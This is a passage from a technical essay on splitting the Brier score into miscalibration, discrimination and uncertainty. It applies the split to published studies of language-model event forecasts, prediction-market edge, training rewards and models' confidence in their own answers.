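The isotonic result measures the forecasts' value to someone who takes a higher number to mean a more likely event. The forecasts are useless to that person, who would do better with the base rate. The binned result measures the information in the forecasts. Anyone who knew about the reversal could replace each forecast $p$ with $1-p$ and lower the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.16.

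The apparent mix-up between answer confidence and event forecasts in Nel's benchmark may have caused a reversal. GPT-5.2-XHigh mostly answered "no", so a higher number probably often meant a less likely event. A DSC near zero would make it look as if the model knew little about the questions, when the real problem was what the number meant. A developer would want to know about the reversal, because its cause may be easy to fix.

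Resolution is uninformative when every forecast is different, but it can reveal a reversal when a forecaster uses a few values many times. With 50 questions at each of the two values above, the 60-percentage-point gap between the frequencies has a standard error of 8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The isotonic decomposition is the better default, with a separate check for reversals. The simplest check is to run the decomposition again on $1-p$, which in this example gives an MCB of 0 and a DSC of 0.09.

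### Rankings that depend on the score

Two forecasters can also swap places in discrimination when the evaluator changes the score. To see why, consider a user who acts whenever the stated probability exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The user pays $2\theta$ for a false alarm and $2(1-\theta)$ for a missed event. Write $S_\theta(p,y)$ for this cost. (If $p$ equals $\theta$ exactly, the cost is $2\theta(1-\theta)$ whatever the outcome.) Subject to technical conditions, Dimitriadis and colleagues write the weighted average behind every proper score as

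$$S(p,y)=\int_0^1 S_\theta(p,y)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The weight $w(\theta)$ sets how much each threshold counts. With $w(\theta)=1$, the score is the Brier score. For example, if the event does not occur, the loss is $2\theta$ at every threshold below $p$, and these losses add up to $p^2$. The logarithmic score has $w(\theta)=1/(2\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 50 at a threshold of 0.01. Putting all the weight on 0.5 gives the share of wrong yes/no calls.

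The recalibrated forecasts and the base rate are the same under every proper score, so discrimination (DSC), like the score itself, is a weighted sum over decision thresholds, with weights that depend on the score chosen. If one forecaster has a higher DSC at every threshold, it has a higher DSC under every proper score. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on the weights.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an example with ten events, five of which occur. The two-value forecaster states 0.2 five times and 0.8 five times. The three-value forecaster states 0 twice, 1 twice and 0.5 six times. Both are perfectly calibrated, so they differ only in discrimination. The table adds two measures to the Brier and spherical scores that Foster and Hart compare. Like the Brier score, the spherical score is strictly proper. It divides the probability of the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$.

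| Score used for DSC | Two-value forecaster | Three-value forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.090 | **0.100** |
| Logarithmic | 0.193 | **0.277** |
| Spherical | **0.1175** | 0.1172 |
| Share of wrong calls | **0.30** | 0.20 |

The difference under the spherical score is negligible, but the difference in the last row is not. A user who acts at a threshold of 0.5 makes two mistakes in ten events with the two-value forecaster. The same user makes three on average with the three-value forecaster, because its forecasts give no guidance on six of the events.

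The two forecasters have the same mean loss at a threshold of 1/3, where a missed event is twice as bad as a false alarm, and at 2/3, where it is half as bad. The two-value forecaster does better between these thresholds, so it is better for users whose two kinds of mistake differ in severity by less than a factor of two. The three-value forecaster is better for users whose mistakes differ by more than that, because its forecasts of 0 and 1 are always right.

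Foster and Hart prove that calibration is less sensitive to the choice of score. If the calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every bounded proper score. This result does not cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

Changing the score can change the ranking, but it doesn't always. In the solar-flare comparison, the four agencies rank in the same order by DSC under the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the share of wrong calls. The overall ranking changed only because the Korean agency's MCB was infinite under the logarithmic score. An evaluator who knows which decisions the forecasts will support can choose the weights to suit them. Otherwise, it makes sense to report DSC under at least two scores.

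### DSC and the area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a more common measure of discrimination than DSC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. DSC measures an improvement in score, but both use only the order of the forecasts.

PAV replaces each dent in the ROC curve with a straight line. In the example with ten forecasts from 0.05 to 0.95, the outcomes from the highest forecast down were 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up one step for each event and right one step for each non-event. The fourth and fifth outcomes make it go right and then up, which leaves a dent. PAV merges the two forecasts, and a diagonal line replaces the dent. It also merges the next three forecasts, which removes a second dent.

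The result is the *concave hull* of the ROC curve, the smallest concave curve that lies on or above it. Each segment's slope depends on the frequency of events in its PAV group, so the slopes decrease along the curve exactly when the frequencies rise with the forecast. In this example, the area under the curve increases from 0.84 to 0.90.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the concave version of the ROC curve for comparing discrimination, because dents in the original curve reflect forecasts in the wrong order. But the original curve is still useful for detecting reversals. The reversed forecaster with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 has an AUC of 0.20, far below the 0.50 for random guessing. PAV turns its curve into the diagonal and raises the AUC to 0.50, which hides the reversal.

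The concave curves also show whether the choice of score can change which forecaster has the higher DSC. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasters cross as often as their curves of mean loss against threshold. If the concave ROC curves do not cross, the forecaster with the higher curve has at least as high a DSC under every proper score, and at least as high an AUC. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, establish a similar result for numerical outcomes and expect such clear dominance to be rare in practice.

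When the curves cross, AUC and DSC can disagree strongly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible events occur. The confirming forecaster identifies 30 of those 100 with certainty and can't tell the other 970 cases apart. The excluding forecaster rules out 500 of the 900 that don't occur with certainty and can't tell the other 500 cases apart. Both state calibrated probabilities.

| Forecaster | AUC | DSC (Brier) | DSC (logarithmic) |
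|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 0.65 | **0.025** | 0.074 |
| Excluding | **0.78** | 0.010 | **0.075** |

The excluding forecaster has the higher AUC because it places more than half of the non-events below every event. Its Brier DSC is lower because it only moves forecasts from 0.10 to 0 or 0.20, while the confirming forecaster raises 30 forecasts to 1. The confirming forecaster would suit someone who needs near-certainty before acting, and the excluding one would suit someone who wants to discard cases with almost no chance.

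The main theoretical objection to AUC is that its threshold weights depend on the forecaster under evaluation. The statistician David Hand raised this objection in 2009, and Delong and Wüthrich extend it to numerical outcomes. For a calibrated forecaster with yes/no outcomes,

$$\text{AUC}=1-\frac{\bar S_{\text{own}}}{4\bar y(1-\bar y)},$$

where $\bar S_{\text{own}}$ is the mean threshold cost when each threshold has a weight equal to the share of forecasts with that value. (The formula that Delong and Wüthrich print for this case omits a factor of $1-\bar y$, which does not affect their argument.)

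Foster and Hart's two forecasters illustrate the problem:

| Thresholds weighted by the forecasts of | Cost for the two-value forecaster | Cost for the three-value forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two-value forecaster | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Three-value forecaster | 0.12 | 0.18 |

AUC compares 0.20 with 0.18, which come from different rows, and ranks the three-value forecaster first, at 0.82 against 0.80. Within a row, both forecasters face the same thresholds, but the two rows give opposite rankings. Delong and Wüthrich prefer DSC because it applies the same weights to every forecaster. This objection to AUC matters less to someone who only wants to know how often events rank above non-events, since that probability has a clear meaning without reference to costs. AUC and DSC also often agree in practice. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a strong association between them across entries in a contest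 to predict which parents would take part in job training.

AUC has an advantage over DSC when base rates differ. Suppose a forecaster gives the higher of two probabilities to 80% of events and 20% of non-events. Its AUC is 0.80 at any base rate. After recalibration, its Brier DSC is 0.09 at a base rate of 0.5 but 0.0046 at a base rate of 0.05. The difference remains after dividing by UNC, because DSC is 36% of UNC at the first base rate and 10% at the second. A lower DSC on a set of rarer events therefore does not show that the forecaster ranks them less well.

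## What does it show about models that forecast yes/no events?

When several language models forecast the same events, they share outcomes and therefore UNC, as the four rain forecasts for Niamey did. Any difference between two models' scores then comes from miscalibration, discrimination or both.

Most researchers who have published components for models that forecast yes/no events used Murphy's binned decomposition. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses the isotonic version, but for scores that predict whether a question is answerable. It compares components only within each dataset, because UNC differs between datasets. For event forecasts, the closest equivalents are an experiment that recalibrated forecasts with isotonic regression and an approximate split computed from published bins.

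### Before and after the training cutoff

Li and colleagues collected 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions in nine subject areas. They gave four Claude models and two Qwen models only the text of each question, with no search results or market prices. Half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, so the Claude models may have seen the outcomes in training. The other half resolved from mid-2025 onwards. The paper gives Murphy's decomposition for "Opus", without specifying the bins or whether this was Opus 4.1 or Opus 4.6:

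| Component | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from mid-2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.023 | 0.012 | −0.011 |
| RES | 0.048 | 0.034 | −0.014 |
| UNC | 0.233 | 0.215 | −0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 | −0.014 |

Opus scored better on events in the second period, which it could not have memorised, but only because their outcomes were less uncertain. Better calibration lowered its score by 0.011 and weaker discrimination raised it by 0.014, so together they made the score slightly worse. A forecaster who stated the base rate every time would have improved by 0.018, more than Opus did, so Opus's lead over that forecast shrank from 0.026 to 0.022.

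Discrimination fell, as expected if Opus had memorized some of the earlier outcomes. But the evidence for a change in either RES or REL is modest, because the two periods contain different questions and the 95% intervals overlap for both RES (0.040 to 0.061 before, 0.027 to 0.045 after) and REL.

Memory can add far more discrimination than this. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) gave newer models 1,300 Polymarket questions that had closed in 2023 or 2024 and told them to use any memory of the event. Claude Opus 4.7 had a Brier score of 0.102, and UNC was 0.211. Since MCB can't be negative, the model's DSC was at least 0.109.

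The paper also has a table of Murphy components, again without specifying the bins, but its numbers are inconsistent. For Opus 4.7 it gives a REL of 0.0102 and a RES of 0.0031, which would imply a Brier score of 0.218, more than twice the stated score. RES would have to be about 0.12 to match the stated score. For the other three models, the table gives RES values between 0.002 and 0.005, but their Brier scores require 0.09 to 0.14. These resolution values are therefore unusable. The table also doesn't cover forecasts of future events. Bhaskara and colleagues collected such forecasts, but the events had not resolved yet, so they could only measure the distance from market prices.

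### How much recalibration recovers

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, fitted isotonic regression to forecasts on 1,917 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between April and July 2025. They then applied the map to forecasts on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The improvement in the Brier score on these later questions estimates miscalibration (MCB) without the upward bias that comes from fitting the regression to the evaluation data.

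| Model | Brier score as stated | After isotonic recalibration | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.021 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.044 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.018 |

The models' scores differ by up to 0.048 on their stated forecasts, but by at most 0.012 after recalibration. Most of the apparent difference in skill was therefore miscalibration. AUC barely changed (from 0.723 to 0.724 for Claude Sonnet 4), as expected, because recalibration preserves the order of the forecasts.

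Future-as-a-label-32B and OpenForecaster-8B are versions of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B that their developers trained to forecast. This training lowered the smaller model's Brier score by 0.028, from 0.185 to 0.157. After recalibration, the trained version's lead shrinks to 0.002. For the larger model, the lead shrinks from 0.021 to 0.003. By this measure, a simple recalibration map fitted to about 1,900 resolved questions would have provided most of the benefit of the extra training.

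Recalibration didn't bring any model close to the human crowd, which scored 0.061. The remaining gap is almost entirely due to differences in discrimination. But the comparison is probably unfair to the models, because the crowd's forecast on Polymarket questions seems to average prices up to the market's close, when traders had news that the models lacked.

The maps also failed when Dai and colleagues applied them to another set of questions, 3,208 from Kalshi. Qwen3-32B's Brier score rose from 0.238 to 0.244 and its ECE from 0.097 to 0.141. MCB therefore describes a model on a particular set of questions, and a correction learned on one set may make forecasts worse on another. Qwen3-32B ranked the Kalshi questions about as well as the others, with an AUC of 0.651 compared with 0.661 on the other set. Its much higher Brier score on Kalshi is probably due mainly to a higher UNC.

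Nel's smaller Kalshi benchmark allows an approximate isotonic split for Claude Opus 4.5, because the paper gives the average forecast and the event frequency in each of ten bins. The binned components are REL 0.020, RES 0.034 and UNC 0.241. The event frequency falls from one bin to the next in three places. For example, the event occurred in 21 of 29 cases with forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, but in only 13 of 24 cases with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8. PAV merges these two bins into one group with a frequency of 34/53, or 0.64. After all the merging, MCB is 0.018 and DSC is 0.032.

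Chance would account for only about 0.006 of this REL, so most of the miscalibration is real. Perfect recalibration would lower the score from 0.227 to about 0.209. Claude Opus 4.5's discrimination is 13% of UNC, close to the 16% for Opus on Li and colleagues' later questions, and neither model could search for news. The other four models in Nel's benchmark seem to have reported confidence in their answers on many questions, rather than the probability of the event, so their components would not describe event forecasts.

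### Proper scores as training rewards

Developers can also use a proper score to train a forecaster. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved news questions, rewarding each copy with a different strictly proper score. They tested the copies on 965 other questions. Of these, 28.5% resolved yes, which gives a UNC of 0.204.

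They used a statistical model, rather than binning or isotonic regression, to attribute the improvement over the untrained model to three sources. Less *bias* means that probabilities are less often too high or too low overall. More *information* means that the forecasts vary more with the outcomes. Less *noise* means that they vary less for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. The last three columns of the table give each source's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

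| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8), more weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
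| Beta(8,8), more weight near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

These sources don't correspond one-to-one to MCB and DSC. Noise affects both, because it makes forecasts more extreme than the evidence justifies and puts some in the wrong order. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from better calibration. Training with the logarithmic reward cut ECE by more than half but raised AUC by less than 0.02, and the reduction in bias contributed most to the improvement. The untrained model beat the base rate by 0.018, and the versions trained with the logarithmic and Brier rewards beat it by 0.039.

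The differences between rewards are less certain, because each row comes from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds each for the logarithmic and Brier rewards. The Brier reward's advantage in AUC disappeared, with both rewards averaging 0.7395. The logarithmic reward still had a lower average ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run had a higher ECE than the Brier reward's best run. In the statistical model, the Brier-trained forecasters still had more information and more noise, which could cancel out in a ranking measure such as AUC.

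### Edge over market prices

A prediction market's price is a much stronger benchmark than the base rate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define an agent's edge as the market's Brier score minus the agent's, so a positive edge means that the agent did better. Both forecast the same questions, so UNC cancels:

$$\text{edge}=(\text{RES}_{\text{agent}}-\text{RES}_{\text{market}})+(\text{REL}_{\text{market}}-\text{REL}_{\text{agent}}).$$

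The first bracket is the gain from better discrimination, and the second is the gain from better calibration. If the market is already well calibrated, an agent can gain little from the second. Any larger gain has to come from separating events from non-events better than the traders do, and any miscalibration in the agent's forecasts reduces it.

The paper illustrates the formula with simulated forecasts, split with ten bins. The simulated agents bear the names of real models, but only as placeholders, so the numbers tell nothing about those models. Three of them beat the simulated market:

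| Simulated agent | Gain from resolution | Gain from reliability | Sum | Actual edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.0072 | −0.0028 | 0.0044 | 0.0049 |
| B | +0.0054 | −0.0044 | 0.0010 | 0.0041 |
| C | +0.0006 | +0.0028 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

Agent A beats the market by discriminating better, and Agent C mainly by being better calibrated. For Agent B, discrimination and calibration together account for only a quarter of the edge. The paper presents the formula as exact, but as Prati and Johari stress, binned components add up to the score of the binned forecasts, not of the original forecasts. The difference between those two scores is often larger than an edge over a market. The formula holds exactly for the original forecasts if DSC and MCB replace RES and REL.

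An edge also takes many questions to detect. If the market price is $b$, the agent's forecast is $p$ and the outcome is $y$, the agent's gain on one question is

$$(b-y)^2-(p-y)^2=b^2-p^2-2(b-p)y .$$

Only the last term is random. If the event has probability $q$, the variance is $4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$, so the noise grows with the disagreement between agent and market. An agent that copies the price has an edge of exactly zero, with no noise. For events near 50% and a typical disagreement of 15 percentage points, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400 questions, and detecting one of 0.005 takes about 5,600.

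Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) provide real forecasts in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 for every agent and varied only how the agents worked together. The agents forecast 100 Polymarket questions that resolved between October 2025 and April 2026. The agents could look up past prices but couldn't search the web. The score components were calculated using ten bins, and uncertainty (UNC) is 0.249.

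| How the agents worked | REL | RES | Brier score | Edge over market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 | −0.001 |
| Three independent forecasts, combined | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 | −0.007 |
| Specialists with a coordinator | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 | −0.009 |
| Debate with mutual criticism | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 | −0.017 |
| Revision until agreement | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 | −0.028 |

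None of the arrangements beat the market, which scored 0.152. The specialists have the highest resolution (RES) and would have scored 0.137 without their miscalibration (REL), but this large lead over the market is probably due to chance. With 100 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an average REL of about 0.017, and chance inflates RES by a similar amount. The differences between arrangements are also uncertain, since the smallest p-value in pairwise tests of the Brier scores was 0.075, before correction for ten comparisons.

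Newer models have come closer to market prices in accuracy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. With access to news and web pages from before that date, the five best models had Brier scores of roughly 0.17 to 0.19. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the best three scored slightly better than the market. By the formula above, 54 questions can reveal only an advantage of about 0.05 or more, so this result is no evidence of a real advantage.

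Wang and colleagues also found that retrieval improved every model's Brier score, and that models which read more pages gained more. They report ECE but no measure of discrimination. Splitting the Brier scores with isotonic regression, with and without retrieval, would show whether reading the news helps models tell likely events from unlikely ones or mainly makes their probabilities less extreme.

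### Questions with different base rates

A model can get a high DSC just by recognising what type of question it faces. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark concern events that happen 50% of the time, and the other half concern events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who can tell the two types apart, but knows nothing else about any single question, states 0.50 for the first type and 0.05 for the second. The overall base rate is 0.275, so

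$$\text{DSC}=\tfrac12(0.50-0.275)^2+\tfrac12(0.05-0.275)^2\approx0.051 .$$

The forecaster's Brier score is 0.149. MCB is zero and UNC is 0.199, so DSC is 0.050, which is higher than the 0.032 for Claude Opus 4.5 on Nel's questions. The forecaster's AUC is 0.78, higher than that of any model tested by Dai and colleagues or Turtel and colleagues.

A forecaster deserves some credit for recognizing that certain kinds of event rarely happen, but the amount depends on the mix of questions. If a share $w$ of the questions are of the unlikely type, the type-only forecaster's DSC is $w(1-w)\times0.45^2$. This is 0.018 at $w=0.1$ and 0.051 at $w=0.5$, although the forecaster uses the same information in both cases. A benchmark's designers can therefore nearly triple this forecaster's DSC by raising the share of unlikely events from 10% to 50%.

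Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's choice of questions had a similar effect. They spread their 100 questions roughly evenly across the range of market prices, so that not all would be near-certain. If prices are calibrated and evenly spread between 0 and 1, anyone who copies them gets a DSC of 1/12, or 0.083. This probably explains much of why their agents, which could see past prices, had a resolution of about 0.1, while Opus had only 0.034 on Li and colleagues' later questions.

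Splitting the evaluation by question type separates the two kinds of knowledge. Compare the type-only forecaster with a better-informed one, who also sorts the 50% questions into two equal groups, states 0.70 and 0.30 for them, and is calibrated:

| Forecaster | DSC on all questions | DSC on the 50% questions | DSC on the 5% questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-only | 0.051 | 0 | 0 |
| Better-informed | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0 |

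On all questions together, the better-informed forecaster seems to have only 40% more discrimination. Within types, the average DSC is 0.020 against zero.

An evaluator can get the same answer here without running PAV separately for each type. The evaluator can use the base rate for each type as the reference forecast instead of the constant base rate, much as Siegert used the previous year's temperature. UNC then falls from 0.199 to 0.149, and the type-only forecaster's DSC falls to zero. With this reference, DSC can be negative. A forecaster who states 0.275 for every question gets −0.051 because they did worse than the type rates. Separate PAV fits keep DSC from going negative and reveal errors that cancel between types, but they overfit more because each uses fewer questions. A market price, where one exists, is another suitable reference. Traders usually know which kinds of event are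 rare, so an agent that knows only this has no advantage over the market.

The same problem affects comparisons between subjects. Li and colleagues found that Brier scores differed much more between subjects than between Claude models, and they conclude that the subject matters more than the choice of model. On the later questions, for example, Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport. But they don't give UNC for each subject. If about 14% of the weather events occurred, a constant forecast of that rate would also score about 0.12. Comparisons within a subject don't have this problem. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.210 on the same 115 weather questions, which is 0.087 worse than Opus 4.1, and that difference can only come from calibration and discrimination.

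When an evaluator sorts questions into more types, more of the apparent difference between the types is due to chance. Nel lists the share of "yes" outcomes for 12 categories, which cover 299 of the 300 questions. Among categories with at least eight questions, the share ranges from 12.5% for financial questions to 60% for questions about companies. A forecaster who gave each question its category's share as the probability would get a DSC of about 0.015, nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's 0.032. But with 299 questions, chance would produce a DSC of about 0.009 even if all 12 categories had the same true rate. The categories therefore explain perhaps 0.006 of real discrimination, and most of Claude's must come from elsewhere, such as narrower question types within a category or knowledge of the individual events.

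## What does it show about a model's confidence in its own answers?

Most published splits of answer confidence use bins. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compute the isotonic miscalibration term (MCB), but only to check results from other calibration measures. The binned studies still show which kinds of confidence carry information about correctness. Their outcomes also depend on the model, which creates a problem that event forecasts don't have.

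### Three confidence signals for the same answers

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered six sets of 500 questions. Three sets ask for facts (popular and obscure topics from PopQA, and the harder SimpleQA), and three ask for mathematical reasoning (school arithmetic from GSM8K, and easier and harder problems from MATH). The study compares three signals of whether an answer is right:

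- **Stated confidence:** the model picks one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and a fixed table turns the label into a probability.
- **Internal probe:** a linear classifier reads the model's internal activations before it starts to answer. Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer would be correct.
- **Sample agreement:** the score depends on how far ten sampled answers agree with each other.

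All three signals were available for 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The models answered 28.15% of these correctly, so UNC is 0.2023 for every signal.

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | REL | RES | REL − RES + UNC | Reported Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | **0.0326** | **0.0017** | 0.0316 | 0.1724 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1529 | 0.1524 |
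| Sample agreement | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | **0.0637** | 0.1466 | **0.1465** |

Of the three methods, stated confidence has the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Sample agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence, and this gain far outweighs the difference in reliability, though it takes about ten times as much computation. The binned terms don't sum exactly to the reported Brier scores, but the gap is at most 0.0011, too small to affect the ranking. The isotonic decomposition has no such gap, because DSC − MCB always equals UNC minus the Brier score. That difference is 0.031 for stated confidence, 0.050 for the probe and 0.056 for sample agreement.

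With 842 questions in ten bins, a calibrated forecaster can get a REL of up to about 0.002 by chance. The REL for sample agreement is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but the values for stated confidence and the probe could be due to chance. The probe's ECE also depends heavily on the number of bins, rising from 0.034 with 10 bins to 0.050 with 15.

### What recalibration did to the result

Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set before scoring them, so the low ECE doesn't mean that these models state well-calibrated confidence. After recalibration, stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 in 9 of the 10 combinations.

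Ghosh and colleagues got very different results when they asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 instead of a label. The models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. They then let the models decline to answer, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. Under these rules, answering has a better expected score than declining whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, but the models declined 27% of the questions on which they had stated a confidence of at least 90. The rank correlation between the numbers and the labels was only 0.13.

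Recalibration probably also inflated the resolution of all three signals. It uses the accuracy of each combination, so even a signal with no information about individual questions would have higher values for easier question sets. The type-only forecaster had the same advantage on questions with different base rates. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 before recalibration to 0.83 afterwards, an increase that Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty.

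Within a question set, sample agreement may therefore have more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. For example, if differences in difficulty contributed 0.02 to each resolution, about 0.012 would remain for stated confidence and 0.044 for sample agreement.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, split the Brier score of stated confidence without recalibrating it. They sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks. They also trained a probe to predict correctness, using only questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. The results for Qwen3-14B on an easy and a hard benchmark are:

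| Benchmark | Accuracy | Signal | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | Stated confidence | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | Stated confidence | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

On SimpleQA, nearly all of the Brier score for stated confidence is miscalibration. The REL of stated confidence ranges from 0.05 to 0.61 across both models in the study and all four benchmarks, compared with 0.002 for the recalibrated labels in the Qwen2.5 study. Binning causes larger mismatches here between the Brier score and the sum of its terms. For stated confidence on SimpleQA, the terms add up to 0.546, while the score is 0.532. UNC also differs slightly between the two signals because the evaluation of stated confidence leaves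 out answers that came without a usable one.

Other self-ratings may be more informative than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right from wrong answers better than confidence did. The best rating for each model had an AUC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence on average, though picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. The study also splits the Brier score, but effort ratings are not probabilities, so their reliability term depends on how the evaluator converts them into probabilities.

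### Uncertainty now belongs to the model

When a model forecasts whether its own answer is correct, the base rate is its accuracy $a$, so

$$\text{UNC}=a(1-a).$$

Suppose model A is right half the time. Half of its answers have an 89% chance of being right, and it states a confidence of 0.99 for these. The other half have an 11% chance, and it states 0.01. Model B is right 90% of the time and states 0.90 for every answer.

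| Model | Accuracy | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Model B has the better Brier score, but its advantage comes entirely from the uncertainty term (UNC). Its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

High accuracy is not the only way to get a low UNC. A model that is right 10% of the time also has a UNC of 0.09, and one that answers every question with nonsense and states a confidence of 0 gets a perfect Brier score. The Brier score rewards honest confidence in an answer, but not good answers. Developers who train models with it therefore need a separate reward for correctness. Xi and colleagues describe one such method, RLCR, which adds a Brier term to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected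 reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

Low accuracy also explains why the probe's Brier score on SimpleQA, 0.076, is the lowest in the study by Xi and colleagues even though the probe has almost no resolution there. Stating the model's accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have scored better, at about 0.061.

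The same effect changes how to read the results of *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 leading models with a person on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the wording of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. The person had internet access and one minute per question.

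| | Accuracy | Brier score | UNC | DSC − MCB | Share of UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 | 28% |
| Person | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 | 50% |

The Brier scores are almost equal, but the person's confidence beat a constant forecast of their own accuracy by a much wider margin. (The person's accuracies in the four equal-sized categories average 66%, not 70.5%, but using 66% would widen the gap.) Some of the person's advantage could come from recognising the type of question. They got 92% of the spatial questions right but only 28% of the unknowable ones, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Just giving their actual accuracy in each category as their confidence would produce a DSC of 0.068.

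ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25%. That is the UNC of someone who is right a quarter of the time. For a model with 82.7% accuracy, the equivalent baseline is 0.143, so a score of 0.16 would beat random guessing while the confidence was worse than useless.

UNC can change when the model stays the same. Lamb and colleagues sample ten answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the final answer from the group with the highest confidence. They compare seven formulas for that confidence, and different formulas can select different answers. On one benchmark, two of the formulas lowered the original model's accuracy. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, also changes which answers the model gives, so it can change DSC as well as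 MCB. An order-preserving relabelling of finished forecasts can change only MCB.

### Comparing models with different accuracies

**Reporting accuracy** alongside the Brier score takes no extra effort and lets readers calculate UNC. Subtracting the Brier score from UNC gives DSC − MCB, as in the comparison with the person. Accuracy also matters directly to users. Suppose a user gains one point for acting on a right answer, loses two for acting on a wrong one and gets nothing for ignoring an answer. A user who acts on every answer from Model B earns 0.70 points per question. With Model A, a user who acts only on the good half of its answers earns just 0.33, because the model's better confidence doesn't make up for its many wrong answers.

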